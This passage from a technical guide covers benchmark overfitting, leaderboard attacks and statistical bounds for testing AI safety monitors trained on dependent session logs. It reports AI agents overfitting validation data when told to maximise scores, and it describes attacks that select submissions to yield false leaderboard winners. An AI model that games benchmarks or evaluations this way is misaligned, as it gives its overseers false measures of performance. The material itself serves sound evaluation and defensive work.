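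*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) compares tuning on the test set with tuning on separate validation data, using 36,000 trained models. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, both methods gave the same test score in 48% of runs, nearly always because they picked the same settings. On MRPC, a dataset for detecting whether two sentences are paraphrases, the scores matched in only 13% of runs. Tuning on the test set did inflate scores, but usually by less than the ordinary variation between runs, and rankings barely changed. However, each run chose among 30 random settings, so the experiment did not test what happens when developers learn from one score before choosing the next system.

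Bertran and colleagues let Claude agents improve models on eight tasks and found no overfitting when the agents saw only validation scores. Replacing the scores with one-bit feedback produced models that did equally well or slightly better on held-out data. The agents overfitted when they could read the validation data and were told to maximise the score at all costs. In that setting, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

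More detailed feedback makes an attack easier. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) built thousands of random rules for sending each prompt to one of two language models. They used the leaderboard's feedback to select rules, then combined those rules by majority vote. They counted a false winner whenever the combined system came first on the reused data but not on held-out data.

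When the leaderboard reported only new records in the overall score, the attack produced a false winner in 49% of trials, averaged over four benchmarks. When it reported the task scores of each system that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks, the rate was 95%. On HELM Lite, one of the four, the rate rose from 0.8% to 99.2%. Each attack used 2,048 or 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development would cause such errors. They also prove that if users can choose how to weight the tasks, the required test set grows as $\sqrt k$ as long as the number of tasks grows with $\ln k$, even if the leaderboard reports only the best score so far.

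Developers can also gain from undisclosed submissions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the voting site Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Providers could publish the best variant and withhold the rest. To measure the effect of luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The difference is within the margins of error of about 20 points, but a provider that can withhold the lower score benefits from any such difference.

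### Advice for a benchmark keeper

Real benchmarks are run very differently from the mechanisms in the theory. All four benchmarks that Allouah and Duchi attacked publish results for every item. Chatbot Arena did not disclose its private submissions, so outsiders could only estimate their number from a sample of the site's battles. The operator of a private safety benchmark could start by publishing a log of every submission, including withdrawn ones. Singh and colleagues recommend banning the withdrawal of scores and limiting each provider's private variants, for example to three at a time.

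The keeper should count independent clusters before opening the benchmark, and set aside some whole clusters as a sealed test set. For the rest, the safest feedback is one bit about a single overall score, with weights fixed in advance. Requiring a minimum improvement gives more protection, but larger margins also hide real progress. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a percentage point reduced the false-winner rate for overall scores from 56% to 8%. Developers who need results by task or type of harm can get them from a separate public set.

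Adding noise to a small benchmark is rarely worthwhile. For 1,000 clusters, 100 queries and the same target as in the table, the private mechanism would need Laplace noise with a scale of 8.5, on scores from 0 to 1. Less noise may discourage casual overfitting, but it does not provide this guarantee. A keeper with millions of independent cases could consider Thresholdout, the reusable test set of Dwork and colleagues. It compares a system's scores on the developer's own data and on the private data. If the scores agree, it reports only that they do. If they differ, it returns a noisy value and uses up part of a fixed budget.

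The keeper should also decide in advance when to retire the set, based on the widest acceptable interval. With 2,000 clusters and 50 queries, the one-bit method gives a half-width of 5.4 points if the keeper stops after three improvements, and 7.4 points after seven. The keeper should retire the set earlier if its cases leak, because the number of possible feedback sequences then no longer limits what developers know about it. The same applies if the leading system does much worse on the sealed clusters than on the test set. Each check against the sealed clusters also uses up some of their protection.

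Whoever maintains a test set can check for overfitting without collecting new cases. Bertran and colleagues gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the winning method, at most 128 tokens long, then checked whether the agent could reproduce the validation result. It failed to do so at all 38 overfitted checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64.

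## Testing a safety monitor that was trained on dependent logs

A safety monitor is a classifier that reads an AI system's sessions and flags unsafe behaviour. Developers often train it on logged turns that people have labelled safe or unsafe, and hold out some of the labelled turns for testing. In the last two sections, the test data influenced a developer's choice of system. A monitor's test score can be biased without any such choice, because a turn in the test set may be closely related to turns in the training set.

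### Leakage across a random split

Suppose a log contains 1,000 sessions of ten turns each. People have labelled 10% of the turns unsafe, and the labels have an intraclass correlation of 0.8 within sessions. A developer trains a crude monitor on a random 80% of the turns and tests it on the rest. The monitor gives each turn the label of the most similar turn in its training data. Turns from one session share names, files and phrasing, so the closest match almost always comes from the same session. Each test turn shares its session with nine others, and the chance that none of them is in the training set is about one in two million.

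A sibling of an unsafe turn is also unsafe with probability $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 82\%$, while a sibling of a safe turn is unsafe with probability 2%. In the test, the monitor therefore appears to catch 82% of unsafe turns and raise false alarms on 2% of safe ones. In a new session, the monitor has no sibling whose label it can copy. If the closest match has an unrelated label, the monitor flags 10% of both unsafe and safe turns, which is no better than chance.

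Neither a larger log nor a clustered standard error would correct this bias. The 82% is a correct estimate of how well the monitor labels the remaining turns of sessions that people have already mostly labelled, but few deployed monitors are used that way.

The remedy is to split the log by whole sessions, so that all ten turns of a session go to the same side. Sessions from one user may also share projects and habits, in which case the developer should split by user. Red-team sessions written from templates should be split by template. The right split also depends on the target population. If most of the deployed monitor's traffic will come from users already in the training data, splitting by user may make the monitor look worse than it is.

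A single long log has no sessions to separate, so the developer has to split it by time, training on the earlier part, skipping a gap, and testing on the later part. For the two-state chain with second eigenvalue 0.9, a gap of 100 steps gives a mixing coefficient of 0.000013, so the test period is almost independent of the training data. A test period in the middle of the log needs a gap on both sides, because the turns after it also depend on it. If the agent rereads its first instructions at every step, there may be no gap long enough.

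Leave-one-out testing leaks in the same way. It trains the monitor on all cases but one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for every case. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) shows that, for independent cases, the average error across these tests is an unbiased estimate of the error of a monitor trained on $n-1$ cases. If the cases are turns, nine other turns from the same session as each test turn stay in the training set. Leaving out one session at a time makes the estimate unbiased again, now for a monitor trained on one session fewer.

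### What uniform stability proves

A developer without test data can still try to bound the generalisation gap from the training data. The monitor's error on its own training turns is usually lower than its error on new turns. Bousquet and Elisseeff bound the difference using a property of the training algorithm called uniform stability. Let $\ell(A_S, z)$ be the loss on case $z$ of the monitor that algorithm $A$ produces from training set $S$. The algorithm has uniform stability $\gamma$ if removing any one case from any training set changes the loss on every possible case by at most $\gamma$. Replacing a case amounts to removing one and adding another, so it changes the loss by at most $2\gamma$.

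Let $R$ be the monitor's expected loss on new cases and $\hat R$ its average loss on the $n$ training cases, with losses between 0 and 1. The proof has two steps:

1. Swap training case $z_i$ for a new case $z'$. If all the cases are independent, the swap leaves the distribution of the training set unchanged, so the expected loss on a training case equals the expected loss on $z'$ of a monitor trained with $z'$ in place of $z_i$. That monitor differs from the original by one replacement, so the expected gap $R - \hat R$ is at most $2\gamma$.
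2. Replacing one training case changes $R$ by at most $2\gamma$ and $\hat R$ by at most $2\gamma + 1/n$. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function that no single independent input can change much, then limits how far the gap strays from its expected value.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the result is

$$R - \hat R \le 2\gamma + (4n\gamma + 1)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

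The bound is useful only if $\gamma$ shrinks about as fast as $1/n$. Algorithms that penalise large weights achieve this. Suppose a linear monitor reads text embeddings of length at most 1, and training minimises its average hinge loss plus $r$ times the squared length of its weight vector. The hinge loss is $\max(0, 1 - ys)$, where $s$ is the monitor's score and $y$ is 1 for an unsafe turn and $-1$ for a safe one. Then a result of Bousquet and Elisseeff, which Mohri and Rostamizadeh restate, gives $\gamma \le 1/(rn)$. The same limit holds if the developer measures performance by the hinge loss capped at 1. The capped loss is 1 whenever the monitor is wrong, so its average is at least the error rate. The error rate itself is not stable in this sense, because a tiny change in a score near zero can flip the decision.

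For 10,000 independent turns and $r = 1$, the 95% limit on the gap is 0.061. But such a strong penalty keeps every score between −1 and 1, so the training loss will usually be far above zero. A weaker penalty lets the monitor fit better but makes it less stable. Once $r$ falls below about 0.05, the limit exceeds 1 and no longer constrains the gap.

Later work improved the bound for less stable algorithms. Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, point out that the 2002 bound gives no meaningful guarantee once $\gamma$ reaches $1/\sqrt n$, and prove one of order $\sqrt{(\gamma + 1/n)\ln(1/\delta)}$. Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, describes further gains that bring the order down to

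$$\gamma\ln(1/\delta) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

and constructs a learning problem in which the gap really is that large, up to a constant factor. No bound that uses only $\gamma$ and the range of the loss can therefore have a better order. Dewasurendra's learner has exponentially many features, so a particular monitor may do much better, but proving it would take more information about how the monitor trains. The constants also matter in practice. For $r = 0.01$ and 10,000 turns, the newest bound gives a 95% limit of 5.4 and the 2002 bound gives 4.9, so neither is informative about a loss that cannot exceed 1.

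### Why removing one turn is not enough

All of these bounds need independent cases. The proof uses independence in step 1, where the swap leaves the distribution of the training set unchanged only if $z_i$ is independent of the other cases. If $z_i$ is the fifth turn of a session, a new case in its place would not fit with turns 4 and 6.

As a simple example of the failure, suppose every training case appears ten times. Removing one copy of a case hardly affects the monitor, because the other nine contain the same information. To find out how the monitor would perform on that case if it were new, we have to remove all ten copies, which can change the loss by up to $10\gamma$.

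If the log consists of independent sessions, the solution is to treat each session as one case whose loss is the average loss over its turns. For $N$ sessions, the linear monitor has stability $1/(rN)$, and the original proof works with $N$ in place of $n$. For 1,000 sessions of ten turns and $r = 1$, the limit rises from the invalid 0.061 to 0.20.

For one long log, Mohri and Rostamizadeh remove a block of neighbours along with the turn. They want to compare the loss on a training turn $z_i$ with the loss on the next turn after the log, $z$, and they proceed as follows:

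1. Remove the $b$ turns on each side of $z_i$ and the last $b$ turns of the log. This takes at most $3b$ turns from the training set, so the difference between the two losses changes by at most $6b\gamma$.
2. The turns that remain are at least $b$ steps from $z_i$ and from $z$. Replace the separated blocks with independent copies, as in Yu's argument, at a cost of at most $3\beta(b)$.
3. Now $z_i$ and $z$ are independent and have the same distribution, so we can swap them at a cost of $2\gamma$.

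The expected gap is then at most $(6b+2)\gamma + 3\beta(b)$. McDiarmid's inequality needs a replacement too, and for φ-mixing logs Mohri and Rostamizadeh use a version that multiplies the random part of the bound by $\Delta = 1 + 2\sum_k \varphi(k)$. Changing a turn near the end of the log can also change what is likely to come next, so the block length enters the random part as well:

$$R - \hat R \le (6b+2)\gamma + 6\varphi(b) + \Delta\big(2(b+2)n\gamma + 2n\varphi(b) + 1\big)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

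With $b = 0$ and no dependence, this is Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound. A longer block makes $\varphi(b)$ smaller but also removes more of the monitor's training data.

If a log of 10,000 steps has the mixing coefficients of the two-state chain, $\varphi(k) = 0.5 \times 0.9^k$, then $\Delta = 10$. For the linear monitor with $r = 1$, the limit is then 60 for $b = 30$, 17.5 for $b = 60$ and 30 for $b = 120$. Even the best of these is useless, and the log would need about 12 million steps to bring the limit below 1. If mixing is slower, with $\varphi(k)$ falling only like $1/k^3$, the gap shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of four times.

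For β-mixing logs, Mohri and Rostamizadeh instead divide the log into $\mu$ blocks of $a$ steps separated by gaps of $b$ steps. They allow the worst possible loss in the gaps and apply the independent argument to the blocks. The limit becomes

$$\frac{\mu b}{n} + 2\mu b\gamma + 2a\gamma + (4a\mu\gamma + 1)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2\mu}}, \qquad \delta' = \delta - (\mu-1)\beta(b).$$

The exponent printed in their theorem is weaker than this by a factor of $a+b$, but the proof supports the stronger exponent. In the example, the best limit is 1.6, using blocks of about 230 steps and gaps of 70. With ten times as much data, the best limit is 0.85. The β-mixing bound is tighter here, even though it assumes less, because it doesn't multiply the block length by $\Delta$.

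Neural networks rarely have a small $\gamma$, so they need a different argument. *A Generalization Bound of Deep Neural Networks for Dependent Data* (Do, Nguyen and Ho, 2023) proves a bound for φ-mixing data whose distribution drifts towards that of the test data. The drift adds to the bound the distance between the two distributions, averaged over the log. The main term grows with the product of the norms of the network's weight matrices, so ten layers with norm 2 each contribute a combined factor of 1,024.

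### A guarantee from a game with delayed feedback

A more recent approach doesn't need a stable training algorithm. Abélès, Clerico and Neu (2024), in *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions*, compare the trained monitor with an imaginary player who goes through the log one turn at a time. In round $t$ of the game:

1. The player chooses a probability distribution $P_t$ over possible monitors.
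2. Each monitor $w$ gets the cost $c_t(w) = \ell(w, Z_t) - R(w)$, its loss on turn $Z_t$ minus its expected loss on new data.
3. The player pays the average cost under $P_t$.
4. The player sees the turn from $d-1$ rounds earlier, $Z_{t-d+1}$.

The player's regret is its total cost minus the trained monitor's total cost over the same log. The trained monitor's average cost is $\hat R - R$, the negative of its generalisation gap, so the gap equals the regret divided by $n$, minus the player's average cost.

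With independent turns and $d = 1$, the player cannot predict the next turn, so each expected cost is zero and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality bounds the average cost. With dependent turns, the player could use turn $t-1$ to guess turn $t$ and choose monitors that do well on it. The delay prevents this by hiding the most recent turns. Given everything up to $d$ steps earlier, any monitor's expected loss can then fall below its long-run value by at most a small amount $\phi_d$, which serves as a mixing coefficient.

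The delay increases the regret. A simple strategy runs $d$ copies of an ordinary player, each of which handles every $d$th round and therefore sees only $n/d$ turns. For a standard player that shifts weight towards monitors with low past costs, the limit on the gap is

$$\frac{dK}{\eta n} + \frac{\eta}{2} + \phi_d + \sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the player's learning rate, fixed in advance, and $K$ is the relative entropy between the trained monitor's distribution and the reference distribution, as in the PAC-Bayesian bounds. With the best $\eta$, the bound behaves as if the log had $n/d$ turns. The game is used only in the proof, so nobody has to run it.

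To apply this to the linear monitor, the developer has to make its weights random, because otherwise $K$ is infinite. Suppose the developer adds normal noise with standard deviation 0.25 to each weight and uses the same noise centred on zero as the reference. With $r = 1$, the weight vector has length at most 1, so $K$ is at most $1/(2 \times 0.25^2) = 8$. On the log of 10,000 steps, the limit is 0.51 without delay ($d = 1$), 0.35 with $d = 18$ and 0.64 with $d = 100$. The lowest limit, 0.35, is far below the stability bounds, but it covers only the noisy monitor.

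*Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion* (Chatterjee, Mukherjee and Sethi, 2024) presents a similar method, developed at the same time. Its imaginary player gets feedback immediately, and the proof instead applies the player's choice at round $t$ to the turn $\tau$ rounds later. This works only if the player's choices change slowly, so the method requires a form of stability, which the paper proves the standard player has. The loss must also change gradually with both the monitor and the data.

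Choosing $\eta$ well largely removes the advantage that Chatterjee and colleagues suggest their bound has when $K$ is large. They suggest it because the delay multiplies $K$ in the other bound and not in theirs. But their bound also contains a term proportional to $\tau\eta$, because a player with a higher learning rate moves further in $\tau$ rounds. Balancing this term against $K/(\eta n)$ leaves a term of order $\sqrt{\tau K/n}$, the same as in the delayed game.

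Each group also describes its own mixing assumption as the weaker one. For high-probability guarantees, Abélès and colleagues assume less, because they restrict only the expected loss, while Chatterjee and colleagues need φ-mixing of the whole log. For the expected gap, Chatterjee and colleagues need only β-mixing. β-mixing averages over possible pasts, whereas the condition on $\phi_d$ must hold after every past, so neither assumption implies the other.

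### When mixing time only adds to the cost

In all these bounds for a single log, slow mixing multiplies the amount of data needed. Maurer's bound, which an earlier section applied to a log without failures, avoids this, and it also covers trained monitors because it holds for every sufficiently smooth loss at once. Suppose a monitor's loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between turns. Let $G$ be the average distance from each turn to the nearest turn at least $\tau$ steps before it. The expected loss on new data is then at most

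$$\max_{i \le n-\tau} \ell(Z_i) + 2LG + \varphi(\tau) + \frac{e\ln(1/\delta)}{n-\tau}.$$

The first term is the highest loss on any training turn up to step $n-\tau$. One misclassified turn raises the capped hinge loss to 1 and makes the bound useless, so the monitor needs almost no training error. Maurer allows a few exceptions, but this loosens the bound. To fit every label, a monitor may need to give sharply different scores to similar turns with different labels, which raises $L$. If $G$ is 0.01, the second term is 0.02 for $L = 1$ and 0.4 for $L = 20$.

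The data also have to be simple enough for new turns to fall close to old ones. If turns spread evenly over a region with $D$ dimensions, halving the typical distance from a new turn to the nearest old one takes $2^D$ times as much data, which is four times as much for $D = 2$ and about a million times as much for $D = 20$. Maurer measured a rapid fall in $G$ for images of rotating objects, which vary in only a few ways, but users' requests to a chatbot vary in many more ways.

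In the worst case, $G$ shrinks only in proportion to $\tau/n$, and the multiplicative penalty returns. Maurer argues that this is not typical, because $G$ depends on how soon the log returns to situations like those already recorded, which can happen long before new entries become nearly independent of old ones. For example, a process might step through $N$ states in a fixed order and occasionally jump to a random one. As jumps become rarer, the mixing time grows without limit, but the process still usually visits every state within the first $N$ steps. An agent that repeats the same maintenance routine every day could behave like this. Even then, the log has to be longer than $\tau$.

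### Compared with held-out sessions

The table gives 95% upper limits on the gap between true and measured loss for the linear monitor with $r = 1$. Each method uses 10,000 turns in total. The single log has the mixing coefficients of the two-state chain.

| Data | Method | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent sessions | Stability, one session as one case | 0.20 |
| 1,000 independent sessions | Train on 800, test on 200 | 0.087 |
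| One log | Stability, φ-mixing | 17.5 |
| One log | Stability, β-mixing | 1.6 |
| One log | Delayed game, noisy monitor | 0.35 |
| One log | Train on 7,900 steps, skip 100, test on 2,000 | 0.27 |

Maurer's bound is missing because it depends on the training error and on $G$. It could be tighter than the other bounds for a single log if both were close to zero.

Holding out sessions gives the tightest limit in the table. The guarantee does not depend on how the monitor was trained, so it applies equally to a large neural network, and it can bound the error rate directly instead of a capped hinge loss. Testing on the end of a single log still requires the mixing assumption, but only to bound the error of a fixed monitor.

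The drawback is that the monitor learns from 800 sessions instead of 1,000. If a developer retrains on all 1,000 after the test, the test does not cover the new monitor. Stability still limits how much the loss can change. Adding the 200 sessions one at a time changes the linear monitor's loss by at most $1/801 + 1/802 + \dots + 1/1{,}000$, or about 0.22. The retrained monitor is probably better than the tested one, but its guarantee is much weaker.

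Sample size is a further problem for monitors, because only unsafe sessions show how often a monitor misses unsafe behaviour. If 5% of sessions are unsafe, the 200 held-out sessions contain about ten of them. A monitor that catches all ten could still miss up to 26% of unsafe sessions, with 95% confidence. If a developer holds out 100 independent unsafe sessions and the monitor catches them all, that limit falls to 3%.
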